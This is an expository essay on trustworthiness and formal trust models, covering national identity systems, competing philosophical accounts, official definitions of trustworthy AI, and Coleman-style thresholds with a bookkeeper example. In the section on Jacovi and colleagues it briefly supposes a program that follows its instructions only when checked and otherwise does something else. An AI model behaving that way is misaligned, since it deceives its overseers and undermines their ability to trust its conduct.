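Smart and colleagues claim only that one-place trustworthiness, or trustworthiness without qualification, is possible. They do not reject two- and three-place trustworthiness, or claim that everyone can be trustworthy without qualification. For example, a soldier ordered to win the enemy's trust and then betray it has to let down one side or the other.

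### National identity systems

A national identity system manages identity data for a whole population and issues credentials that people show to public offices and private firms. Citizens, officials and companies all depend on it but want different things from it. If trustworthiness is relative to the trustor, it is hard to see how one system could be trustworthy to all of them.

Many existing systems can't detect when someone is trusting them with too much and warn that person. Smart and colleagues therefore want the people in charge of a system to correct expectations beforehand by publishing what it will and will not do. They would also like these commitments to be machine-readable, so that the system could check every request against them and refuse an official's request for data it has committed to keep private.

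The commitments must not conflict. If the designers commit the system to protecting citizens' privacy and also to doing whatever officials ask, it will fail one group when an official asks for private data. But commitments may have conditions. A privacy guarantee might cover law-abiding citizens and lapse for someone who has carried out a terrorist attack. Smart and colleagues would also let citizens control some of what the system does with their data, much as people change the settings on a new phone until it behaves as they expect.

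This is sensible advice, but a designer could follow it while believing that trustworthiness is always relative. Smart and colleagues also argue that the one-place view "best serves the interests" of people trying to build trustworthy identity systems. It may, but that is a reason to wish the view were true. Hieronymi made the same point about trust, arguing that the benefits of believing something are not evidence for it.

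A more serious difficulty is that citizens often can't do without the system. Bill can take his secrets to someone else once Jane has turned him away, but a citizen who reads that the system will pass her data to any official who asks may still need it to see a doctor or collect a pension. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* mentions such inescapable dependencies, in which people have to count on something they gravely doubt. If a government announced this policy prominently, nobody would have a false expectation, so its system would count as highly trustworthy on the expectation-oriented account, even though few of the people who had to use it would call it trustworthy.

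### What a refusal can and cannot do

A trustee has to know its own limits to refuse the right requests. Smart and colleagues accept this, and say that it has to judge its own abilities, compare each request with its existing commitments and explain its refusals. But the bookkeeper may sincerely and wrongly believe that she can handle foreign tax returns. If she accepts the work, the owner's expectation turns out to be false although nobody has deceived anyone.

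She would need to know her vulnerabilities equally well. To turn down the bank password in time, she would have had to foresee that her lender would offer to cancel her debt and that she would be tempted to accept.

People also know their limits better in some fields than in others. An accountant may know exactly which tax returns are too hard for her but have no idea how badly she drives. She will then turn down the returns she can't handle but still offer people lifts. Her trustworthiness therefore depends on the task again, because the reply to Robbins works fully only for someone who knows her limits about equally well in everything. We need experiments to find out how far a person's honesty extends from one situation to another, and tests to find out whether an AI system's behaviour does.

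Bystanders are another problem for the expectation-oriented account. Suppose the blue drone flies over a village whose inhabitants have never dealt with either army. If they have placed no trust in the drone, it can't disappoint them, even if it bombs them. Smart and colleagues could answer that the villagers do trust armed forces to spare them, just as pedestrians stepping onto a crossing trust cars to stop. But then blue force could prevent the error by scattering leaflets that tell the villagers to expect no mercy. Warning the villagers is better than not warning them, but it doesn't make bombing them any less wrong. The account therefore allows someone to be perfectly trustworthy while treating people terribly, as long as she warns them first.

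Giving every error the same weight ignores the fact that some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a hospital porter has promised to bring blood to the operating theatre and a newspaper to a patient on the ward, but has time for only one. If both errors weigh the same, he has no reason to choose the blood. Clearly he should, because the patient in the theatre may die, but this means taking the trustor's exposure into account. He could still be impartial by giving equal weight to equal losses, and that may be enough for Smart and colleagues. Even so, nobody could then work out how trustworthy he is without knowing who depends on him and for what.

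Sometimes what would count as an error is unclear. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, argues that existing theories don't specify well enough what a trustworthy person should do when she has discretion. An owner who asks his bookkeeper to take care of his taxes may never have thought about how she should read an ambiguous rule. If he hasn't, she can't decide by doing what he expects, because he has no expectation.

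The verdict may also leave out what an enemy soldier most wants to know, which is whether the drone will shoot him. If he hears that the drone is trustworthy without qualification, he learns only that it will not trick him.

### Commitments, signals, character and obligations

Katherine Hawley's account of trustworthiness, in *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), is close to the expectation-oriented one. Smart and colleagues quote her view that to be trustworthy "is to live up to one's commitments". This means keeping existing commitments diligently and taking on new ones cautiously. As in her account of trust, the motives for keeping them don't matter. Her account differs from theirs over expectations the trustee did nothing to encourage. If a neighbour wrongly assumes that the bookkeeper will do his tax return, and she knows this but has made no commitment, she breaks none by keeping quiet, but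 on the expectation-oriented account she ought to tell him.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that on Hawley's account an agent can be trustworthy by making no commitments. They imagine a self-driving car that never commits to driving anyone. It has no unfulfilled commitments, but they think it is less trustworthy than a car that accepts passengers and sometimes lets them down. Smart and colleagues face the same objection, since the car misleads nobody. They could reply that the car is useless rather than untrustworthy. However, people usually call someone trustworthy to help others decide whom to depend on, and nobody would recommend depending on this car.

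Hawley has a partial answer, at least for people. She holds that we take on some commitments indirectly, by entering roles and relationships, including commitments to take on further commitments. For example, a doctor who turned away every patient would fail to meet a commitment she took on by becoming a doctor. Simion and Kelp doubt that this helps with machines, because a particular diagnostic program has a design plan that could be the source of its commitments, but the general kind "diagnostic program" has no design plan.

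Under Karen Jones's 2012 account, an agent cannot be richly trustworthy by refusing everything. Alfano and Huijts quote her definitions in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*. B is trustworthy to A in a domain if B is competent there and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what he is counting on her to do. B is *richly* trustworthy to A if there are at least some such domains and she is willing and able to signal to him reliably which they are. These signals serve much the same purpose as the refusals that Smart and colleagues describe, but a car that accepts no passengers would not be richly trustworthy, because no one could count on it in any domain.

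Alfano and Huijts extend Jones's idea from a single partner to people in general and call the result *global* rich trustworthiness. They define it only as a matter of degree, because they think nobody could have it towards every possible partner. Someone has more of it if she is trustworthy to more people or in more fields, or if she gives more weight to others' dependence on her. A hermit who turns everyone away has almost none, even if he misleads nobody. On this view, calling someone trustworthy without naming a trustor or a task sums up many three-place facts, much as an average mark sums up a pupil's results in different subjects.

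Nancy Potter's account comes closer to one-place trustworthiness. Simion and Kelp report that she regards trustworthiness as a virtue. A trustworthy person can be counted on to take care of what others entrust to her "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is". How she responds to someone depends on her relation to him and on her other virtues, such as justice and compassion. So a good driver would refuse the terrorist and spare the pedestrians, showing the same character to both. This is a good reply to the argument from conflicting interests. It helps less with limited competence, since a person of good character may still be unable to land a plane, unless good character includes the modesty to decline tasks beyond one's competence.

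Simion and Kelp think accounts like Potter's and Baier's require a psychology too human to apply to AI systems. They define trustworthiness by obligations instead. Someone is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if she has the strongest possible disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it. The further she falls short of that disposition, the less trustworthy she is.

They then explain what it means to call someone trustworthy without naming a task. "George is trustworthy" is true in a conversation if George comes close enough to the maximum for all the tasks that matter in that conversation. The context determines which tasks matter and how close is close enough. If someone calls George a trustworthy *babysitter*, the tasks include watching and feeding the children. If she calls him trustworthy without naming a role, the tasks depend on the practical interests of the people talking.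 Interests can matter even when the speaker names a profession, since a physician's patients and her hospital's stakeholders care about different parts of her work.

On this account, the owner's reference is a complete sentence and may well be true. The next employer will know from the job which tasks it covers. People similarly call a jockey tall without adding "for a jockey".

The account also works well for the examples that seemed to show that trustworthiness is relative. The car has no obligation to drive into a crowd, so failing the terrorist doesn't make it less trustworthy. Robbins's wife has no obligation to fly planes or to do any of the infinitely many other things she can't do. The drone is a harder case because the two armies will disagree about what it ought to do, and we can't use the account to judge whether it is trustworthy until someone has settled that question.

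### Whether "A trusts B" comes first

Some philosophers reject the three-place form even for trust itself. According to *Trust within Limits*, Domenicucci and Holton hold that trust is fundamentally a relation between two people, like love or friendship. On their view, a woman can trust her brother without trusting him to do something in particular, just as she can love him. Faulkner (2015), in *The attitude of trust is basic*, argues that "X is trusting" and "X trusts Y" are both more fundamental than "X trusts Y to do something".

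Faulkner also speaks of a one-place form, "X is trusting", but it describes the trustor, not the trustee. A person can be trusting by temperament even if the people around them are untrustworthy, so Faulkner's view is not a defence of unqualified trustworthiness.

The two-place view has more bearing on trustworthiness. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* argues that trust is the fitting response to trustworthiness, as fear is to danger, so an account of one limits what we can say about the other. If the basic form of trust is "A trusts B", the basic form of trustworthiness is presumably "B is trustworthy to A", which still specifies a trustor but not a task.

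*Trust within Limits* defends a compromise in which the basic form of trust is "X trusts Y in domain D". It argues that only domain-specific trust makes sense of how trust is related to goodwill, distrust and trustworthiness. The woman who trusts her brother may have no particular task in mind, but she would not let him take out her appendix, and she would be surprised to hear that this showed a lack of trust. Trust in a domain fits both facts, because a domain is broader than a single task but still has limits. Philosophers on all sides can agree that the brother should not operate, since their dispute is about which form of trust explains the others.

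### Official definitions of trustworthy AI

Public bodies that want trustworthy AI systems have often described trustworthiness by listing properties. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote an assessment list with seven requirements, which Simion and Kelp give as human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. These headings refer to people and society in general, but not to a particular trustor or task.

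ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international technical specification from 2022, does refer to trustors. Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, quote its definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Applying it requires knowing who the stakeholders are and what they expect. The definition resembles the expectation-oriented account and shares its weakness, since a company can meet expectations by lowering them. But it also requires that someone be able to check whether expectations are met, which helps a user who has no reason to take the company's word.

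Fettweis and colleagues also quote a text from NIST, the American standards institute, in which a system's trustworthiness rests on "the concept of assurance". They take this to mean that trustworthiness is an objective property of the system. The quoted phrase mentions neither a stakeholder nor a context of use.

They propose measuring an "absolute" and a "relative" trustworthiness, and illustrate the difference with DES, an encryption method from the 1970s. Finding a DES key takes about as much calculation as it did then, but computers have become so much faster that an attacker can now do in minutes what used to take years. The absolute value would describe the cipher itself and stay the same, while the relative value would fall. A bank choosing a cipher today needs the relative value, which depends on the attackers as well as the cipher. Fettweis and colleagues also accept that a system's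 level of trustworthiness is always relative to what a given user expects.

Trustworthiness still depends on who the user is even if we list more properties, because some properties conflict. Fettweis and colleagues note that confidentiality and availability weaken each other and that better security often makes a system harder to use. An emergency ward that needs a patient's records at once may want a different balance from a clinic that treats celebrities.

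How people use a system also matters, and a list of properties leaves this out. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same code fix written by an AI agent. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, its correctness and fit with the surrounding code matter most. If the agent installs it without review, the damage an error could do matters more, because nobody may notice the error until the software fails.

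Researchers in AI ethics disagree about what trustworthiness is. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. They note that in the wider literature, some authors treat trustworthiness as an attribute of the trustee and others as a perception held by the trustor. They conclude that the concept is contested and that people with the power to define it shape what it means.

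Purves, Sturm and Madock complain in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that people who propose such lists have not explained why the listed properties make a system worthy of trust. In their own analysis, a trustworthy system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts about the decision, and provides public evidence of both. They apply this analysis only to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for some treatment, good or bad.

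Simion and Kelp make the same complaint but base their explanation on a system's functions. An artefact has a *design function*, which comes from its maker's intentions, and may also have an *etiological function*, which comes from its history. Knives are still around partly because earlier knives cut things and people benefited, so cutting is their etiological function. Simion and Kelp hold that functions give rise to norms, and that an AI system's obligations come from these norms.

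This explains why a system can work as its makers intended and still be untrustworthy. Suppose a company designs a cancer-diagnosis program that can't recognise even simple tumours. The program works as designed, but diagnostic programs exist because they find tumours, and Simion and Kelp hold that this etiological function takes precedence over the designed one.

A property belongs on the list for a kind of system if systems of that kind need it to function properly. A credit-scoring program should be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why so that they can improve their credit. Simion and Kelp think a diagnostic program need not explain much to patients, because most of them could not follow the explanation.

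A sympathetic critic has objected that this account works well for diagnostic programs but not for YouTube's recommender system. The recommender survives because it keeps people watching, which brings in advertising money, and it sometimes keeps them watching by recommending conspiracy theories. If every etiological function creates obligations that matter for trustworthiness, the recommender is highly trustworthy as long as people keep watching, which can't be right. Simion and Kelp could count only functions of representing things accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. But this would also exclude a program whose function is to write useful code, which hardly belongs in the same category as the recommender.

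They might answer that etiological functions depend on a benefit, and that the recommender benefits YouTube more than it benefits the viewer. This seems to be the best reply, but they would then have to say *whose* benefit counts, which brings back the trustor that their definition leaves out.

### The task, the trustor and the trustee

People who call trustworthiness relative may mean that it varies with the task, that it varies with the trustor, or that it is not a property of the trustee at all, and some of these claims are more plausible than others.

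If trustworthiness includes being able to do the task, it is hard to deny that it varies with the task. Smart and colleagues agree that Robbins's wife can't fly a plane, but they deny that this makes her less trustworthy, because they count her honesty about what she can do rather than her ability to do it. A passenger would want to know both whether she can fly and whether she is honest about it.

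Whether a person's trustworthiness varies with the trustor depends largely on the person's motives. Jane may keep Sarah's secrets because she likes Sarah, and a bookkeeper who is honest only to keep her job has no such reason to be honest with a stranger. The trustworthiness of a bookkeeper who would be ashamed to cheat anybody varies much less. So many people's trustworthiness depends on who is trusting them, but this isn't part of what trustworthiness is. Even the bookkeeper who would be ashamed to cheat can't serve two people who want opposite things, but she can often foresee the conflict and tell one of them to find someone else.

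Both claims are compatible with trustworthiness being a property of the trustee. In arguing for relativity, Smart and colleagues briefly conclude that it is not, because the trustworthiness of the terrorist's car seems to lie in the "eye of the beholder". But the car runs the same program whether the terrorist or a pedestrian is looking at it, just as a key that opens only one of two locks has the same shape whichever lock it is tried in. Banu describes competence and her other criteria as the trustor's perceptions and not as fixed characteristics of the trustee, but she is asking how people *assess* trustworthiness. They can get it wrong, as the drivers who avoided the honest mechanic did.

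But the trustee's surroundings also affect what she is likely to do. The bookkeeper's debt is a fact about her, while the lender who threatens her is part of her surroundings. If she moves to a town where he can't find her, it may become safer to trust her with a bank account, although her character hasn't changed. Her new employer therefore has good reason to ask about the lender, regardless of her reference.

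## Formal models: when the beliefs justify trusting

Once the new employer has asked about the lender, he still has to decide whether what he has learned justifies giving the bookkeeper the password. Formal models of trust represent the trustor's beliefs as numbers, or at least as yes or no, and provide a rule for when he should go ahead.

### A probability and a threshold

*Can we trust trust* (Gambetta, 1988) defines trust as a *subjective* probability, meaning the trustor's own estimate. We trust someone when we think it likely enough that he will do something good for us, or at least nothing harmful, for us to consider cooperating with him. Gambetta defines calling someone trustworthy the same way, which is harder to accept, because the honest mechanic whom the whole town avoids would then be untrustworthy until the town changed its mind.

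The definition also leaves open how likely is likely enough. The sociologist James Coleman had already worked out an answer in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from 1981–82. His main example comes from a book about London's merchant bankers. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephones the bank Hambros. A shipyard in Amsterdam won't release his repaired ship unless it gets £200,000 in cash, and he will lose at least £20,000 if the ship lies idle over the weekend. The manager at Hambros telexes a bank in Amsterdam, and within minutes that bank promises the yard its money, though nobody has signed anything.

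Coleman compares the manager's decision to a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the trustee does what he is trusted to do, *G* what the trustor gains if he does, and *L* what the trustor loses if he doesn't. Both amounts are differences from what would have happened without any trust. A trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk should go ahead if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

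p × G > (1 − p) × L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × G gives Coleman's condition:

p / (1 − p) > L / G

Solving for p gives the threshold that Gambetta left open:

p > L / (L + G)

If the trustor could gain as much as he could lose, he needs a chance of more than one half that the trustee will keep faith. Hambros needed a far higher chance because it could lose much more than it could gain. If the manager expected the favour to bring in £2,000 of later business (an invented figure) and put £200,000 at risk, the threshold would be about 0.99, so he should have refused even if he was 98 per cent sure of the shipowner.

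Morton Deutsch spoke of trust only when the possible loss is greater than the possible gain, or in Coleman's terms, when the threshold is above one half. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) object that this excludes many ordinary cases for no good reason, and cite Coleman in support. People who take small risks for large benefits still depend on someone, although they need less trust to do so.

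### The bookkeeper in numbers

The bookkeeper example and its numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Coleman. The owner of the furniture firm thinks there is a 0.95 chance that the bookkeeper is able to do the work, a 0.95 chance that she is willing to do it honestly if she is able, and a 0.95 chance that nobody will turn her against him if she is both. Multiplying the three gives a p of about 0.86.

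Suppose a good bookkeeper would make him £10,000 better off than doing the accounts himself, and a bad one would cost him £40,000. In thousands of pounds, G is 10 and L is 40, so the threshold is 40/50, or 0.80. He should trust her, and on average he will be nearly £3,000 better off. If L were 190, the threshold would be 190/200, or 0.95, and he shouldn't trust her.

An owner who considers his beliefs one at a time could easily get the second case wrong. He is 95 per cent sure of her ability, and equally sure of her honesty and of her safety from pressure, but p is the chance that she passes all three tests. For p to reach 0.95, each of the three chances would have to be above 0.98.

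The table shows how the verdict changes with the owner's evidence and his stakes.

| The owner's situation | p | G | L | Threshold | Should he trust her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0.86 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| He hears about her debt and lowers the third chance to 0.80 | 0.72 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | No |
| A customer pays a large advance into the account | 0.86 | 10 | 190 | 0.95 | No |
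| He finds a safe alternative worth £5,000 more than doing the accounts himself | 0.86 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | No |

The bookkeeper is the same in every row. She had the debt before he heard about it, and she has nothing to do with the customer's advance or the alternative.

The owner's p is an estimate about her and her circumstances, while the threshold depends only on what he stands to gain (G) and lose (L). With a p of 0.86 and a G of 10, he can accept an L of up to about 60. A referee could therefore honestly call her a good risk for anyone who stands to lose less than six times what they stand to gain.

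If unqualified trustworthiness means being trustworthy whatever the stakes, no one with p below 1 has it, because some possible loss is always large enough to make trusting them a mistake. "George is trustworthy" can still be true in a weaker sense. On Simion and Kelp's account, it is true if he is close enough to maximally trustworthy for the purposes of the conversation, and Coleman's condition is one way to work out how close that is. The condition is easier to apply to Smart and colleagues' trustee, who declines what she can't do, because the owner needs to know only how often she succeeds at the tasks she *accepts*.

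### When the three chances are not independent

The owner was right to multiply, because he estimated how likely the bookkeeper was to be willing *if able*, and how likely she was to be safe *if able and willing*. Someone else might estimate each chance separately, from what he knows of bookkeepers in general, and multiply those. That gives the right answer if the chances are *independent*, meaning that whether a bookkeeper has some of these qualities has no bearing on whether she has the others, but it can give the wrong answer if they aren't.

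Suppose that of 100 bookkeepers, 95 are able, 95 are willing and 95 are safe from pressure. If the same five fail on all three counts, 95 are fit to be trusted, but if a different five fail on each count, only 85 are. Multiplying the three chances gives about 86. An owner who uses that figure and whose threshold is 0.90, as in the last row of the table, will turn the bookkeeper away, though in the first case he should have hired her. The error can be much larger when the separate chances are lower. If each is 0.80, the chance that all three hold can be anything from 0.40 to 0.80.

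In practice the three are often connected. Skill and access make a bookkeeper more worth corrupting, so a more capable one may be less safe. The owner's evidence can connect them too. If he believes all three things about her because of one reference, and the reference is forged, he loses his grounds for all three.

Assuming independence can also make him too bold. Suppose he hires a second bookkeeper, equally good, and has both approve every payment, so that one fit bookkeeper is enough to stop a bad one. Each has about a 14 per cent chance of failing him. If the failures are independent, there is only a 2 per cent chance that both fail, so p rises to 0.98 and he can safely leave the large advance in the account. But if both owe money to the same lender, whatever corrupts one may well corrupt the other, and in the worst case he is no safer than with one.

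### Models with separate parts

Coleman represents everything the owner believes about the bookkeeper as a single number. Computer scientists needed more detail because they wanted to build programs that decide for themselves which other programs to depend on.

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, set out one of these models in a doctoral thesis, with the aim of embedding it in an artificial agent. The agent works with *situational trust*, its trust in another agent in a particular situation, and with a *cooperation threshold*. *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of Marsh's later textbook, explains them as the answers to two questions: how much trust do you have in this situation, and how much do you need? If T is the trust that A has in B in situation s, and N is the trust that A needs there, then A cooperates when

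T(A, B, s) ≥ N(A, B, s)

Coleman's condition has nearly the same form, with p as the trust the owner has and L/(L + G) as the trust he needs. But Marsh does not think trust is a probability. He recalls being drawn to Deutsch's talk of subjective probability when he was looking for a way to represent trust in a computer, and then coming to doubt it. People may reason about trust as if estimating a probability, but in the end they either trust or don't.

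Castelfranchi and Falcone ask what the trust consists of. In their model, A trusts B to perform an action that will achieve one of A's goals. A believes that B can do it, that B intends to, and that B will stick to that intention. A should also believe that B is confident of being able to do it, since it is hard to trust someone who doesn't trust himself. To these they add *opportunity*, which covers everything outside B that could help or hinder. A's degree of trust is the product of how strongly A holds the beliefs:

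trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone also calculate the strength of the belief that B is willing by multiplying the strengths of two other beliefs, that B intends to act and that B will persist in that intention. They assume that all these strengths are independent, so their formula has the weakness just described.

The model has no separate term for the trustee's vulnerability, but represents it as lower willingness or lower opportunity. The bookkeeper whose lender offers to cancel her debt may not persist, so her vulnerability lowers her willingness. The courier stuck behind a closed road still intends to deliver the parcel, so his vulnerability lowers his opportunity instead.

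The division is useful because it shows what the owner could do about his doubts. Suppose he gives one bookkeeper 0.95 for ability, 0.80 for willingness and 0.95 for opportunity. He gives another 0.95, 0.95 and 0.80, because she would have to work with the bank's unreliable software. The product is about 0.72 for both. He might raise the first bookkeeper's wages or help with her debt, but for the second he should change banks. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a trustor may reasonably treat the two differently even if he can change nothing, since some people would rather depend on a good colleague in bad conditions and others on a doubtful colleague in good ones. Coleman's condition can represent such a preference only through G or L.

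They also allow a trustor to limit the loss he will accept, whatever the odds, whereas in Coleman's model a large enough gain can make up for any loss. An owner who would go bankrupt if he lost £100,000 might sensibly refuse to risk £190,000, even if the bookkeeper's p is 0.99.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, turned this theory into a logic that a computer can, in some cases, check automatically. It has separate operators for *competence trust*, A's belief that B is able to achieve a goal g, and *disposition trust*, A's belief that B is willing to. In simplified notation, with P_A for the probability that A assigns and q for the level required, the two are

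competence: P_A(B is able to achieve g) ≥ q

disposition: P_A(B is willing to achieve g) ≥ q

A third operator, *dependence*, covers A's belief that it needs B or would do better by relying on B. The logic also represents time, so a designer can ask whether a user will *eventually* trust a robot to finish a task.

Their running example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests her money with him, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40 and then either share them equally or keep them all. If she doesn't invest, both keep what they have. Alice could gain 10 dollars or lose 10, so by Coleman's condition she should invest if she thinks Bob is more likely than not to share. She needs only disposition trust, since Bob is obviously able to do either. If she assumes that he cares only about money, she has to expect him to keep the 40 dollars, so she won't invest, although both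 would be better off if she invested and he shared.

Beliefs in this logic depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can represent how Alice's trust changes as she watches Bob. This makes the logic realistic but hard to use. Huang and colleagues prove that the general checking problem is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer for every system and every question about trust. They also identify restricted versions that a program can solve, some of them efficiently.

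Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, set a stricter standard, which they call *actual trust*. Their trustor may not go by reputation or past behaviour alone. It trusts another agent with a task only if it can verify that the other is able *and* committed to deliver it now. A delivery vehicle with a perfect record may have a flat battery this morning. Another may have a full battery and be parked round the corner, but have promised its next three hours to someone else. In simplified notation, A trusts B with task t only if

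Able(B, t) and Knows(A, B) and Committed(B, t, A)

where the middle term means that A is fully aware of B's abilities. The same vehicle may pass for five kilograms of groceries and fail for a passenger.

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah built the model in Event-B, a method for developing software in steps. They started with ability, then added knowledge and commitment. They also stated two general properties, that no agent trusts itself with a task and that for every trustor and every task, at least one trustee can deliver it. A software tool proved automatically that adding a new trust relation to the abstract version of the model never breaks either property. Such a proof protects against bad system design, but it doesn't ensure that a vehicle with a charged battery exists.

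This model uses publicly announced commitments in place of intentions, because the designers of a safe system should not assume that agents can read each other's plans. Burgess's Promise Theory, in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), also assumes that no agent can see inside another, and each agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. Burgess warns that an agent may promise more than it can deliver, by accident or on purpose, as when an airline sells 150 tickets for 100 seats. He also holds that anyone who chooses to depend on a promise can blame only their own policy if the other party breaks that promise. This would not excuse Hawley's colleague for breaking an agreement to share tomorrow's lunch, but it is sensible advice for a designer, since someone who plans for broken promises will arrange a second supplier.

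Actual trust suits vehicles that report their battery levels truthfully, and the model assumes that agents cooperate and share information. It suits the bookkeeper less well. The owner can test her skill and have her sign a contract, but he can't verify that nobody will ever get her to betray him, and if he could verify everything, he would hardly need to trust her.

### Trust in a stated contract

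So far we have taken the owner's beliefs as given numbers. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) also ask where a belief came from. They argue that a person who uses an AI system always trusts it to keep some *contract*, which may be as simple as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. The user need not write the contract down, but anyone who discusses trust in the system should state it.

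They show why with a credit-scoring program that is right only half the time, so nobody would trust it to be correct in general. But suppose an explanation reveals that it is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. A loan officer can then trust its scores for those groups, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

In their definitions, a system M is *trustworthy to* a contract C if it is capable of keeping C. A person H trusts M to keep C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does. H's trust is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness caused it. In the notation of causal inference, with W for whether M can keep the contract and T for H's trust, trust is warranted if

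T under do(W = yes) differs from T under do(W = no)

where "do" means that someone changes the system itself and then sees what happens to the trust.

For example, a company with plenty of money may build an accurate diagnostic program and give it an attractive interface. If a doctor trusts the program because of the interface, her trust is unwarranted, because she would trust it just as much if its diagnoses were bad. Her trust is still correct, since the program is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the company later puts a worse program behind the same interface, the doctor will trust it just as much, and her trust will no longer be correct.

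Warranted trust also differs from justified trust. The landlord whose tenant forged his bank statements was justified in trusting him, but her trust was unwarranted, because the statements would have looked the same however much money he had.

Jacovi and colleagues think that a person's trust in a system can be warranted in two ways. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and finding that it reasons as it should, much as a patient trusts a doctor who can cite respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's results, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Results are good evidence only if the test cases resemble those in which the person will depend on the system, so a bookkeeper's record with small domestic accounts is poor evidence of how he will handle large foreign ones.

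They also propose a test for warranted trust. A researcher measures how much people trust a system, secretly makes the system worse or better, and measures their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. People would need enough time with the altered system to notice the change, or the researcher will wrongly conclude that they don't care how good the system is.

Such a test also needs a task in which something is at stake. Jacovi and colleagues examined ERASER, a collection of language tasks for studying explanations, and found that only two or three of the tasks were both laborious enough for people to need help and serious enough for a mistake to matter. Under Coleman's condition, the threshold is zero when L is zero, so someone may accept the system's answer while thinking it almost worthless.

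This definition of trustworthiness has a gap, because a trustee can be *capable* of keeping a contract and still break it. The bookkeeper is capable of keeping hers on the day she pays a supplier that does not exist. A program could likewise be capable of following its instructions but do something else when nobody is checking. The difference hardly matters for a simple classifier, because what it can do and what it will do are much the same. For any trustee with more than one option, the definition needs to require that the trustee *will* keep the contract, which makes intention and vulnerability relevant again.

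### Williamson's objection

The economist Oliver Williamson thought that all such calculation has nothing to do with trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote him as saying that "calculative trust is a contradiction in terms". In his view, a banker who weighs gains, losses and probabilities is taking a risk, and calling it trust adds nothing. Williamson would keep the word for special relationships between family, friends and lovers. He also thought that using it in business does harm, because only innocent people take it seriously, and cynics profit from them.

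Williamson applied this even to Coleman's example of a lonely schoolgirl who lets a boy she hardly knows walk her home through a wood, and he assaults her. Coleman describes her as having trusted him. Williamson thinks that talk of trust explains nothing here, and that she either misjudged a risk or could not think of a polite refusal in time.

Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that if trust were only a subjective probability, Williamson would be right to drop the word. But the probability has to be based on something. They imagine the girl's father asking his son about the boy. He asks about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than how likely the boy is to attack her, and ignores the boy's talent for drawing and the colour of his car. A theory that starts with the probability can't explain why the father asks about some things and not others, or why a promise or a training course should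 change the probability.

This is a good argument for looking at the beliefs behind the probability, but a weaker defence of the word "trust", because the swindler has beliefs of this kind about the widow. He also has little to lose by asking her for money, so he easily satisfies Coleman's condition without trusting her.

Williamson is therefore right that the calculation does not distinguish trust from a well-judged risk. But Coleman can accept that, because he was concerned with trust as an action, such as handing over £200,000 or walking into a wood. Friends and swindlers alike can use his condition to judge when it is sensible to *rely* on someone. The condition also fits Hieronymi's distinction between trusting and entrusting, since an owner who is desperate for help has a lower threshold but the same p.

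People in close relationships may still have a threshold for trusting, even if they don't calculate it. A man who gives his brother a spare key without a thought would probably hesitate before guaranteeing his brother's mortgage. His opinion of his brother is the same in both cases, but guaranteeing the mortgage could lose him his house.

### Where the numbers come from

A formal model can show that someone's beliefs and decisions are inconsistent. If an owner is 86 per cent sure of his bookkeeper and stands to lose 190 to gain 10, but still gives her the password, he has to revise one of those figures or his decision, or accept that he likes taking risks. Writing the condition down also identifies quantities he may have overlooked, such as the value of his best alternative, the loss he could not survive, and how much one bookkeeper's failure would make another's more likely.

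A formal model can't supply the probabilities it needs. Coleman notes that the probability p is often the least known of the three quantities, and the manager at Hambros told his interviewer the same thing when he described his decision as a simple equation with one unknown: "Will it work out?" Furlong points out in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* that the economic view of trust assumes people can attach a probability to any future event. The more elaborate models make similar assumptions. In Huang and colleagues' logic, the modeller has to provide a probability distribution to represent what an agent thinks about the others' likely goals and intentions.

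Small errors in these inputs can reverse the decision. The owner trusted his bookkeeper because 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.86, which is above 0.80. If he had put each of the three chances at 0.92, p would have been 0.78 and he should have refused. He probably could not tell 0.95 from 0.92 through an interview or a reference. Real trustors may not reason this way, and *Trust Versus Rationality*, a psychologist's paper, finds trust between people hard to reconcile with rational choice.

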